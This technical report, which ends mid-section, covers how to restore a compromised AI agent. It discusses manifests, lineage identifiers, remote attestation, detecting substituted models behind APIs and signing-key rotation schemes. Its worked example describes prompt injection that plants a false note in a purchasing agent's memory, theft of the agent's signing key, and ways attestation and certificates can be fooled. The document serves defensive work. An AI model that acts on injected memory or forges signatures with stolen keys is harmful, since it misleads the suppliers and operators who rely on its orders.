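# Restoring a compromised AI agent: checking its lineage and revoking its authority in multi-agent systems

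## What has to be restored after an agent is compromised

An AI agent is a software system in which a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, order goods and pay invoices. To do this work, an agent needs authority, such as permission to spend from an account or read a database, and a way to prove that the authority is its own. An attacker who compromises an agent may alter its components, steer its actions from outside, or copy the secrets it uses to identify itself.

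To recover a compromised agent, someone has to establish what the attacker reached, withdraw the authority the attacker could misuse (revocation), and choose an earlier saved state to restart from. The people and systems that deal with the agent will also need evidence that the restarted agent descends from a state recorded as good. An agent's lineage is the recorded chain of parents leading back to the grant that started it.

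### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights do nothing by themselves, so a surrounding program assembles a text, passes it to the model, reads the reply, runs whatever action the reply calls for, adds the result to the text and repeats the process. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published jointly by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for taking a range of actions. Larger systems may contain many sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

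The model receives text from several sources. One is the prompt, which contains standing instructions that the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent and controls the machine it runs on) has written in ordinary language. Another is the descriptions of the tools, which are programs the model may call, such as a payment interface or a search engine. Configuration files fix the remaining settings, such as which version of the model to use. Memory consists of notes, summaries and records of earlier conversations that the agent saves during one task and reads back during another.

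Different parties change an agent's parts at different rates. A model provider may replace the weights every few months and the deployer may edit the prompt every few weeks, while the agent rewrites its memory all day. Anyone checking whether an agent has changed therefore first needs a manifest, which is a list of its parts.

### Hashes, keys, certificates and tokens

The comparison relies on hashes, which are short, fixed-length strings that a program computes from files of any size. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes instead of whole files.

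Proof of identity relies on key pairs. A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may know. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the private key and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement in which an issuer ties a public key to a name, normally for a limited time.

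An access token is data that an authorization server issues and an agent sends to a service with its request. The service reads what the holder may do and until when from the token, or looks it up. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that agents often carry long-lived tokens and keys of this kind, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. This also affects recovery, because a backup of an agent includes its configuration files and so may contain working credentials.

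### Same software, same principal, still authorised?

Three questions are easily confused after a compromise: whether the agent is the same software as before, whether it is the same principal (the party that others recognise under a given name and hold to account), and whether it may still act. Hashes provide evidence about the software, signatures and certificates about who is acting, and tokens and the grants behind them about what that party may do. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

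An employee might copy every file of a purchasing agent to a laptop while the private key stays in a hardware module on the company's server. Every hash would match, so the software would be the same, but the copy could not sign as the original and nobody would have given it permission to buy anything. A deployer may also legitimately start two agents from identical files and give each its own name and budget. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on limiting what agents may do, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that tasks sharing one model can differ in both identity and permissions.

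A thief who copies an agent's private key can sign purchase orders from a ten-line script, without using any of the agent's software. The supplier's signature check succeeds because it shows only that someone used the key, not who. The agent's grant is still in force, so the supplier ships the goods and records the orders under the agent's name.

A restart procedure has to restore an agent's state without restoring authority that has since been revoked. Suppose an operator withdraws an agent's authority to make purchases on Monday, and on Tuesday an engineer restores the agent from Sunday's backup. The files match and the agent's key was never stolen, so it is the same software and the same principal, but it is no longer authorized to buy anything. It could still do so if the backup included Sunday's token and that token still works.

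Zhou and Zhang define authority as the scope of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. A permission is one specific allowed operation, and a grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. They also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the uses it is allowed to make of them. A restored agent may therefore be able to invoke its payment tool without being authorized to make payments.

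Restoring an agent therefore involves at least three separate jobs: cleaning its files and memory, replacing its keys, and confirming what the operator still wants it to be allowed to do, such as spend money. An attacker can still use a stolen key after the files are clean, and a new key doesn't remove false entries from memory.

### Why agents are harder to restore than ordinary services

When an intruder breaks into an ordinary web shop, the operator can wipe the server, reinstall the program from a trusted source, change the passwords and restore the customer database from a backup. Much of that procedure also works for agents. In its August post, NIST describes shared credentials, long-lived keys and over-broad access as problems that have troubled identity management for decades. That seems right for those problems, but the old procedure is poorly suited to other properties of agents.

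Agents are easy to copy and fork. Two agents started from the same saved state diverge immediately because each accumulates its own memory, but both can show the same genuine history from before the fork. They may also share a name and claim the same budget. A cloned web server causes less difficulty because it usually has little history of its own. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

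The larger difference is memory, which agents fill from text written by strangers, such as web pages, e-mails and supplier documents. An attacker can place instructions or false statements in this text so that the model acts on them, a technique known as prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang attribute this weakness to how agents decide what to do. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which and keep that logic apart from untrusted data. An agent chooses its actions while running, based on a context that mixes instructions with outside observations. Once it saves a summary of a poisoned page, the attack persists after the session ends, even though the deployer's files are unchanged. A hash of the memory will have changed, but memory changes every day in normal operation, so a different hash is not evidence of an attack.

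The deployer can discard the agent's memory if its tasks are short and self-contained, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. But a purchasing agent without its memory may lose its record of which orders are open, which invoices it has paid or what terms a supplier agreed to. Only some of that information will exist in other systems.

Agents also delegate, letting other agents act with part of their authority. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plan, and that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. So stopping a compromised agent does not stop the work it has already delegated.

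Lastly, agents do not repeat an action identically, because language models ordinarily choose their words partly at random and the web pages and services that agents consult change from day to day. An administrator can restore an old copy of a database and replay the log of later transactions to reach its present state, but an agent restarted from last week's copy and fed the same messages may order different goods from a different supplier. So nobody can compute what an uncorrupted agent would have done and compare it with what the compromised agent did. Repeating an operation is also risky, as Zhou and Zhang describe. If the confirmation never arrived, the outcome is unknown, and a retry may carry out the operation a second time, so a payment agent could pay twice.

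### A purchasing chain with a false note in it

A small example shows how these difficulties combine. An operator, O, authorises two purchasing agents, A and B. Both authorise a payment agent, P, to pay for what they order. P authorises D, a currency agent at another company, to exchange money when a supplier wants a foreign currency. O's grants to A and B are the authorization root, the original grants from which every later delegation starts. No agent controls them. Each night at 00:00, the deployers save a snapshot of every agent, which is a copy of its state from which they can restart it.

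A has a budget of 100 units. The attack on it proceeds as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 10, 00:00 | Nightly snapshot. A has spent 35 units. |
| Day 10, 09:00 | A false note about a supplier enters A's memory. |
| Day 11, 15:00 | B stores a summary that it received from A. |
| Day 12, 14:00 | An attacker copies A's signing key. |
| Day 15, 10:00 | The alarm. A has spent 60 units. |

When the alarm comes, the false note has been in A's memory for five days and one hour, and the attacker has had the key for two days and twenty hours. O doesn't know this yet, and has only the alarm, a series of snapshots, and logs that may look normal. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, describes guidance warning that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

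The three questions have different answers for A at the moment of the alarm. Its code and prompt may well be the same as on day 10, but its memory has changed. A signature made with its key after 14:00 on day 12 no longer shows that A was the signer. A still has its authority, because O has withdrawn none of it, and has 40 units left to spend. The snapshot from day 10 at 00:00 predates both the note and the theft, but it records 65 units left. Restarting A from that snapshot without correcting the figure would give A back the 25 units it has spent since then.

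Each of the other agents is in a different situation from A. B's key is safe, but its memory contains a summary that may derive from the false note. P may never have seen the note, but it has been acting on authority that came partly through A and partly through B, and losing one source doesn't necessarily mean losing both. D belongs to another company, and O cannot give orders to that company's deployer.

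### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a series of documents on agent identity since early 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could be used for agents. It was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. The candidate standards include OAuth, for issuing and delivering access tokens; SPIFFE, for giving running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which can create, update and revoke identities across several systems.

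Booth and colleagues ask the public how to manage issuing, updating and revoking agents' keys, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, and which controls can reduce the impact of a prompt injection after it has occurred. They do not ask how to restore the agent afterwards, which state to restore it from, or how to verify the result. They also set aside external agents from untrusted sources for now, and D could easily be one from O's point of view.

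Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as still planned. The August blog post drew on those comments. It covers how people issue, share and scope credentials, but not recovery. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. They therefore bear on whether an agent may still act.

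The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include "Recover" as one of five stages. Its only practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. The agencies also list "clean recovery baselines" and drills of recovery plans as preparations. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers.

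A further limit on the scope matters for A. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. A footnote counts actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection as instructed, so they are not considered the primary cause of such an incident. On that reading, the false note would most likely be an ordinary cybersecurity matter, covered by NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), on which the October practices build. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists updating that guidance among the key areas for future work. Zhou and Zhang also include recovery among the open problems in controlling what agents may do.

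## Deciding what counts as the agent

Agent A's manifest has to list everything that makes up A for security purposes, with a hash of each part. If the deployer leaves a part off the list, an attacker can alter it and every hash will still match in a later comparison.

### Writing the manifest

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps control of agents' authority while the agents rewrite, copy and roll back their own software. The prototype uses a manifest of exactly eight fields and rejects any manifest in which a field is missing, empty or unknown. Six of the fields are hashes, and the other two, the control path and the proposer, are identifiers.

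| Field | What it fixes | What an attacker could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that runs the agent | Make the program send a copy of every order elsewhere |
| Control path | The outside checks that each protected action must pass through | Route payments around the checks |
| Enforcement configuration | The settings of those checks | Raise a spending limit |
| Memory policy | The rules for what the agent stores and reads back | Let the agent store strangers' text as fact |
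| Model route | Which model receives the agent's requests | Send the requests to an altered model |
| Policy compiler | The program that turns a written policy into enforceable rules | Loosen the rules while the written policy stays the same |
| Proposer | Who put this version of the agent forward | Propose a change and approve it too |
| Skills | The agent's added abilities and the software they depend on | Add a skill or alter one |

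The manifest has no separate fields for prompts and tools. Zhu and Wang leave them to an extension that each deployer must define, and state that their results do not cover any part the manifest omits. Suppose A's deployer uses only the eight fields and keeps the prompt outside the code files. An attacker could then add an instruction to A's prompt to treat one supplier's invoices as already approved, and the manifest would still match.

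The manifest also leaves out the contents of memory, since it covers only the policy for managing them. The false note that entered A's memory at 09:00 on day 10 broke none of the storage rules, so A's manifest on day 15 is the same as on day 9. Adding the contents to the manifest would not help much, because someone would have to approve a new manifest after each new note. Hashing the memory separately with each nightly snapshot is more practical. O can then confirm that the snapshot from day 10 at 00:00 is the one the deployer saved that night, though the hash can't show whether the notes in it are true.

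Tools raise a different problem because a deployer often cannot see their code. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) hashes the source code of open tools, which reveals when an attacker has replaced a tool's code but kept its name and version number. For closed tools, Zhou can hash only the public description, which gives the name, version and request format. A provider could rewrite such a tool completely without changing the hash. To O, the currency agent D looks much like a closed tool because another company runs it.

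A strict manifest can also block legitimate changes. In Zhu and Wang's tests, 14 of 32 cases were legitimate changes, such as a harmless rewrite of the code or a reduction in what the agent could do. A simple rule that refused any agent whose hashes had changed rejected all 14. Their own system decided all 32 cases correctly, but the test data included the effect of each change. A manifest shows that a part has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is harmful.

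### An identifier for each lifetime

Two agents started from identical files have the same manifest hash, and so does an agent restored from its own backup. Zhu and Wang therefore distinguish an agent's contents from its generation, which is one authorised lifetime of the agent. A registry outside the agent's control computes an identifier for each generation:

generation identifier = H(population, root, root epoch, grant hash, sequence number, parent, ancestor set, manifest hash)

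H is a hash function. The population is the group of generations that share one ceiling on their combined authority. The root is the authorization root, which for A is O's grant. The root epoch is a counter that rises when a new root replaces an old one. The grant hash fixes the exact terms, such as A's budget of 100 units. The sequence number comes from a second counter, which never decreases or repeats a value. The parent is the generation before this one.

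The ancestor set contains one hash for the root grant and one for each generation of the lineage, from the first to the present one. Because the set is complete, a service can check whether someone has revoked any ancestor without tracing the chain step by step. Before hashing a record, the registry adds a label for its type, so that nobody can pass off a manifest hash as a generation identifier.

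Suppose A has been generation 1 since O set it up, and nobody has changed its listed parts. On day 15, an engineer restores A from the snapshot taken on day 10, and the registry records the restored copy as generation 2.

| Input | A before the restore | The restored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A and its successors | The same |
| Root, root epoch and grant hash | O's grant of 100 units, epoch 1 | The same |
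| Sequence number | 1 | 2 |
| Parent | None | Generation 1 |
| Ancestor set | Root grant, generation 1 | Root grant, generation 1, generation 2 |
| Manifest hash | Hash of A's listed parts | The same |

The new sequence number alone would produce a different identifier, even if the two copies were identical byte for byte. Zhu and Wang prove that a rollback always receives a new identifier, provided that the counter never repeats and nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. If O revokes generation 1's whole lineage, the restored copy has to start from a fresh root, and its identifier again differs from the old one.

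A payment service can therefore refuse generation 1 and accept generation 2, even though comparing their files would not distinguish them. The service still needs proof of which generation is calling, because anyone can present an identifier. The prototype checks that the hashes in its records agree, but it does not verify signatures or authenticate callers. The attacker who copied A's signing key on day 12 could present generation 1's identifier and sign with generation 1's key.

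### Whether the model belongs to the identity

Designers disagree about whether an agent's identity should change when its model does. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) excludes the model from that identity. Its architecture, OurArk, divides an agent into a body, private state and a reasoner. The body is a versioned collection of code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests, and the private state includes memories, credentials and logs. The reasoner is whichever model currently answers the agent's requests, and replacing it does not change the agent's lineage.

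*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, September 2026) extends the same two researchers' idea. It defines the lasting agent as an identity record, a memory and a body. The model, the host machine and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) can all be replaced. Memory may grow during a move, but each version must continue the recorded history of the one before. That rule would reveal whether someone had wiped or replaced A's memory, but A's false note would pass because A stored it in the normal way.

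Zhao and Zhao tested the design on an agent that already had a history. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from the coding agent Codex to Claude Code, and then from the chat service Slack to Telegram. Its identity and memory hashes, the version of its body and 22 past task numbers survived. In a separate supervised study, five round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, succeeded at the first attempt. The tasks were simple sums, and they had no independent evidence of which models had answered. They conclude that the records survive a change of model, but do not claim that the agent behaves as it did before.

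Zhou treats the model as part of the agent's identity. A capability-bound certificate ties an agent's public key to its model, its tools and limits on what it may do. Services grant access only while the hash of the agent's current tools matches the one in the certificate and its model is the one named there. After any change, a person or organisation has to authorise the agent again. Zhou deliberately excludes memories and conversations, so checking these certificates would not reveal the false note either.

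The two designs lead to different recoveries. Suppose O learned that someone had also tampered with A's model. Under OurArk, the deployer could switch models at once, and A would keep its name, history and open orders. But A's identity would show neither the tampering nor the repair. Suppliers who had agreed to deal with A because of tests on the old model would be dealing with an untested one. O would also need separate deployment records to find out which orders the tampered model had placed.

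With Zhou's certificates, switching models would stop A from buying anything until somebody approved it again. The delay is useful if it makes someone test the new model, but it is a problem if A has urgent orders to place. The certificate also identifies a model only by provider, name and version, without a hash of the weights, so it would stay valid if an attacker altered the weights without changing those details. It would lapse only when the deployer moved A to a clean model with a different name or version.

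Re-approval also takes work. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds. The computing time is trivial, but the estimate leaves out the time people spend approving the changes. Zhou suggests accepting ranges of tool versions and renewing short-lived certificates automatically, both of which save time by letting some changes through unexamined.

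Zhu and Wang's scheme avoids the choice between a permanent identity and a new one. The manifest includes the model route, so changing the model creates a new generation and requires a new authorization decision. The parent field links that generation to the old one, so a supplier can see that A has changed and where it came from. This arrangement seems better for recovery, provided the manifest entry identifies the actual weights wherever anyone can hash them.

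### Checking the files and the machine

A supplier that receives A's manifest has no reason yet to believe that A matches it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present correctly issued identity credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with.

Model signing lets a deployer check that the weights it downloaded are the ones the publisher signed. The publisher hashes the weight files and signs the list of hashes. After downloading the files, the deployer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes, and compares them with the signed list. Even if they match, the model may contain hidden defects, and the deployer may later load different files.

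The deployer can repeat such comparisons every time the agent runs. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) calls the model only if the model, each approved tool and a hash of the standing instructions match values recorded at set-up. This is useful to a deployer who trusts its own machine, but a supplier cannot verify the result because the comparison runs inside one process and produces no signed report. The simulation also does not recheck agents that a request later reaches in another organisation, as when a request from P reaches D.

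Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Intel processors, which can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). If A ran in a protected virtual machine, a supplier could check it as follows.

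1. The supplier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before, so that A's deployer cannot answer with an old report.
2. The processor supplies a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loaded when it started A's virtual machine.
3. Software inside the virtual machine adds the challenge and any further hashes, such as one of the model's weights.
4. A protected component signs the measurement and the added data with a key that the supplier can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The signed result is a quote.
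5. The supplier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hashes with reference values for the approved version of A.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's signed report inside the main processor's quote, so one signature covers both. If any check fails, the system takes the machine offline.

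The slowdown from this protection has become fairly small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% in output speed on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with some standard software configurations, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They did not measure the overhead of attestation itself, which may be small. In *EnclaveX* (2026), adding an attestation layer to a protected virtual machine did not slow the model further. Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose system also hashes the model, its inputs and its outputs, report less than 11% overhead for common operations.

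In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues used attestation on a working agent to try to prove that its answers had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe or false content. The guardrail ran in an Amazon enclave, and each quote included a hash of the request and the answer. Producing a quote took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Encryption and network relays made the guardrail and the agent 25–38% slower, and the larger machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one. In simulated attacks, the checks detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the quote and all 100 changes to the answer.

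The experiment also shows how narrow such a proof can be. Jin and colleagues left the agent out of the measurement to keep its design private, and the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service that the enclave could not measure. A valid quote therefore proved that the guardrail had run, but not which agent was behind it. It also did not prove that the guardrail was effective, and one of the guardrails detected only 54% of unsafe content.

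Secret code creates a similar problem, because a supplier learns little from a program's hash without knowing what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy in which an auditor inspects the code privately and ties the audit to the code's hash. The supplier can then check that A is running the audited program without seeing the code.

Attestation also tends to cover only what happens up to the moment the software loads. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) notes that attestation has traditionally established the state of a platform, and proposes attesting instead whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its job. An ordinary quote for A would be correct every day from day 10 to day 15, because the note arrived after the software had loaded.

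Attestation depends on the security of the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the secret underlying attestation from one generation of AMD processors. A verifier should therefore check which processor signed a quote and whether researchers have since broken that processor's security.

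### Checking a model behind an API

Many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers through an API, which returns only the answer, so the customer cannot hash the model's weights. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantized one, whose weights are stored less precisely. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier tests by Gao and colleagues, in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. A provider can also degrade a model by mistake, as when a fault in Anthropic's service made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone detected it (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

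Small rounding differences between machines, or between busy and quiet moments on one machine, can change the text a model produces. This complicates the obvious test, which is to run the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, with its random choices switched off, answered the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts.

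Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. A model writes one text token at a time, meaning a word or part of a word (these have nothing to do with access tokens). It gives every possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The program then adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

If the provider and the verifier start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same noise. The verifier runs the provider's text through its own copy of the model and finds the token it would have chosen at each position. It subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for its own choice. The result is zero when the tokens match, small when rounding has changed a close choice, and usually larger when the provider has used a different model. The verifier averages the results over many tokens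 and compares the average with that of machines running the model correctly.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A small change in temperature was harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. The main restriction is that the verifier needs the reference weights, so the method suits open models.

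Zhou compares whole answers instead, which requires access to the same model but not to its weights. Across nine models from seven providers, two answers from the same model matched on 54% of characters on average, against 11% for answers from different models. The same-model figure varied widely, with 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 17% for Kimi K2.5. Zhou's best single cut-off was about 15%, so many genuine answers from Kimi would probably fall below it.

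In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden behaviours into three small open models, and the comparison detected at least 90% of the altered versions in every configuration. It could still miss an alteration that rarely changes the model's answers. If a substituted model gives visibly different answers to a fraction *p* of requests, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 passed checks, the verifier can be 99% confident only that *p* is below about 9%. A model that favoured one supplier in 1% of A's requests would pass all 50 checks about 60% of the time.

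Verifying one agent in a chain is also not enough. Zhou proves that if nobody can verify an agent in the middle, verifying the agents after it does not restore confidence in the result. Rerunning P's model could show that P handled A's order correctly, but not that A's model produced the order.

A provider could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that it ran a particular model, without revealing the model's weights. Generating such a proof is still far too slow for A's purposes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

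Customers have the weakest evidence when the model is closed. *One Token Is Enough* proposes asking everyday questions many times and comparing the distribution of one-token answers with that of the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers another test for whether the model behind an API has been substituted. O could collect such answers while it trusts the service and repeat the questions after an alarm. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but O could not tell a new model from a new setting, and it would have no evidence about the model it started with.

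*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test customers can run will reliably catch a provider determined to hide a change of model, and that hardware attestation is the strongest option. The provider would have to run the model in a trusted execution environment and publish a hash of the weights, which doesn't reveal the weights themselves. O could then record that hash in A's manifest and check on day 15 that the service was still using the same weights. Without the provider's cooperation, O can record only the provider, model name and version, and has to trust the provider that these still refer to the same weights.

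## Giving agents signing keys that can be replaced after theft

The attacker who copied A's signing key at 14:00 on day 12 can sign as A without A's software, so checking A's files or machine may never reveal the theft. A needs a new key, but suppliers recognise A by the old one, and the attacker can also use that key to sign an announcement of a "new" key. A's deployer therefore has to decide, before any theft, who may replace the key and how suppliers will recognise a genuine replacement.

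### Where the key is kept

The simplest way to give an agent a signing key is to store it in a file or setting that the agent's tools can read. An attacker who hijacks the agent, for example through prompt injection, could then make it send them the key. With that copy, the attacker can sign as the agent from anywhere, even after the deployer has switched the agent off.

Alternatively, the deployer can keep the key in the runtime, the program that runs the agent and carries out its actions. The agent requests signatures from the runtime and never receives the key. A hijacked agent can still request signatures on bad orders, but the runtime can refuse orders above a limit and log the rest. The requests end when the deployer stops the agent. An attacker who breaks into the machine itself can still steal the key from the runtime's files or memory.

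A hardware module generates an agent's private key and signs with it without ever releasing it, which protects the key from theft. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) proposes a design that uses the security chips found in most modern servers. In this design, an attacker who controls a machine's disk and memory cannot move the machine's identity to other hardware, but can use the chip to sign for as long as the break-in lasts. According to the proposal, the chip also proves only which machine is connecting, not whether the machine is healthy.

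A hijacked agent can request signatures but not copy its key, whether the key is in the runtime or in hardware. Keeping the key in hardware helps when the attacker takes over the machine. Neither arrangement would have protected A from the false note, because A signs any order the note leads it to place. The theft on day 12 was possible only because A's key was stored where software could read it.

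### Letting an issuer replace the key

SPIFFE is a standard for identifying running programs, which it calls workloads. It gives each one a name, such as spiffe://buyer.example/agent-a, that does not depend on any key. SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, issues a credential when a program requests one. First, the machine running the program proves its identity to a SPIRE server. SPIRE's local software then inspects the program's attributes, including its container image and user account. If these match a registered entry, the program receives a private key and a certificate that ties the key to its name.

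If someone steals the key, the server certifies a new one under the same name, and the old certificate soon expires. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, certificates last one hour by default and signed tokens five minutes. These short lifetimes also limit how long an agent can keep working after a revocation. An administrator can ban a compromised machine from proving its identity again.

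The weakness is automatic renewal. SPIRE's checks, like attestation, would miss the false note in A's memory, so A would have received a fresh certificate every hour for five days. SPIFFE also assumes that one workload cannot steal another's credentials, and leaves the deployer to isolate workloads from each other.

Anyone who steals an issuer's signing key can certify a false key for A, B or any other agent under that issuer. SPIRE's own signing keys last 24 hours by default. After a theft, an administrator can create a new signing key, switch to it, mark the old one as compromised and remove it from the trust bundle, the list of issuer keys that workloads accept.

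The 2026 proposal uses two independent issuers for the same names, each with its own machine and keys. If an attacker compromises one, the administrator shuts it down and rebuilds it with new keys while the other keeps issuing certificates. The rebuild needs no backup of secret keys, because the list of registered workloads is an ordinary file under version control and the machines can use their chips to verify their identity again.

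This makes recovery easier but does not make forgery harder. Every workload accepts certificates from both issuers, so an attacker who steals either issuer's key can impersonate any agent until the administrator removes that key from the bundle. According to its documentation, the component that joins the two issuers is not yet ready for production, although SPIFFE reports that some sites already use it in production.

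### Committing to the next key in advance

Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, does without an issuer. KERI derives an agent's identifier from its first key and records every later change of key in a log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Its main protection is pre-rotation, which means publishing a hash of the next key long before anyone uses that key. For A, with public keys K0, K1 and K2, it would work like this:

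1. **Inception.** A's deployer generates two key pairs, K0 and K1. The first log entry contains K0 and the hash of K1, and the deployer signs it with K0's private key. A uses K0 for its daily work, and the deployer locks K1 away.
2. **Rotation.** To replace K0, the deployer publishes an entry that reveals K1 and contains the hash of a new key, K2. The deployer signs it with K1's private key. A supplier hashes K1, checks that the result matches the first entry, and accepts K1 as A's current key.
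3. **Attempted rotation by a thief.** A thief who has only K0's private key writes an entry that names the thief's own key, X, as A's new key. The supplier hashes X, finds that it does not match the hash of K1, and rejects the entry. The thief cannot sign as K1 either, because its private key has never been on A's machine.

Until the real rotation reaches the suppliers, though, the thief can sign anything that A signs with K0, including purchase orders. KERI also lets an agent record a delegation in the log with its current key, so the thief could appoint another agent to act for A. When the deployer rotates to K1, the new entry can override any such delegation, which remains visible on a disputed branch of the log. The rotation does not recover goods that a supplier has already shipped on a forged order.

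Smith offers a stricter mode in which every log entry must be a rotation, with any delegation or other important act embedded in it. Each key then signs only one entry, so a thief who copies it afterwards cannot add another. This mode requires a new key for every act, and the next private key must be available each time, which makes it harder to keep that key away from the agent's machine.

Pre-rotation gives little protection if the deployer stores K1's private key beside K0's. A thief who takes both can rotate first and commit to their own next key. Under Smith's rule, witnesses keep the first valid version they see, so the deployer's later rotation would look like the forgery. Smith describes this loss of control as irreversible.

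Delegated identifiers reduce that risk. If A's identifier is a delegate of O's, replacing A's key requires both A's next key and a matching entry in O's log. A thief therefore needs keys from both A and O, and even then O can reverse the change by rotating to its own unexposed next key. This seems to be the best form of KERI for agents, because O needs a way to regain control of A anyway.

Pre-rotation remains central to the current version, 1.1, of Trust Over IP's *KERI specification* (2026). It is optional in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method*, a specification for identifiers hosted on websites. An agent's retired keys can still be dangerous, since a thief may use them to try to rewrite earlier parts of the log.

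### Requiring several people to agree

If one key controls recovery, an attacker needs to steal only that key. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates safely, divides the power to replace keys among several holders. A root file lists the holders' public keys and a threshold, the number of holders who must sign. A new root file must meet both the old file's threshold and its own. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then version 2 must be signed by at least two holders listed in version 1 and at least three listed in version 2.

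The files are numbered, and a client must not skip any. A supplier that has been offline for a year can download each version in turn and check every key change up to the present. In 2024, Sigstore, a project for signing software, had five root holders, each with a hardware key, three of whom had to sign by default.

With a three-of-five threshold, O could lose any two keys, or have them stolen, and the other three holders could still replace them. A thief with three keys could take over completely. The Update Framework calls safe recovery from this "nearly impossible" and advises replacing the root keys through a separate channel. Raising the threshold makes it harder to steal enough keys but makes accidental loss more serious. If O required all five signatures, one broken hardware key would block any replacement.

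Three people cannot sign every purchase order A issues, so a threshold better suits replacing keys, which happens rarely. A would keep an ordinary signing key for daily use, and whoever delegated to that key could replace it by signing a new list. An attacker who controls the server that distributes the lists could withhold the new one, and suppliers would continue to accept the stolen key until the old list expired. The lists therefore need short lifetimes.

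### Undoing a hostile change within 72 hours

The social network Bluesky identifies accounts through a method called did:plc. Under PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), each identifier has one to five recovery keys, called rotation keys, listed in order of authority. Any of them can sign changes to the identifier, including changes to the list itself. Best practice is to use a separate key with no power over the identifier for everyday signing. A central directory checks each change and adds it to a public log.

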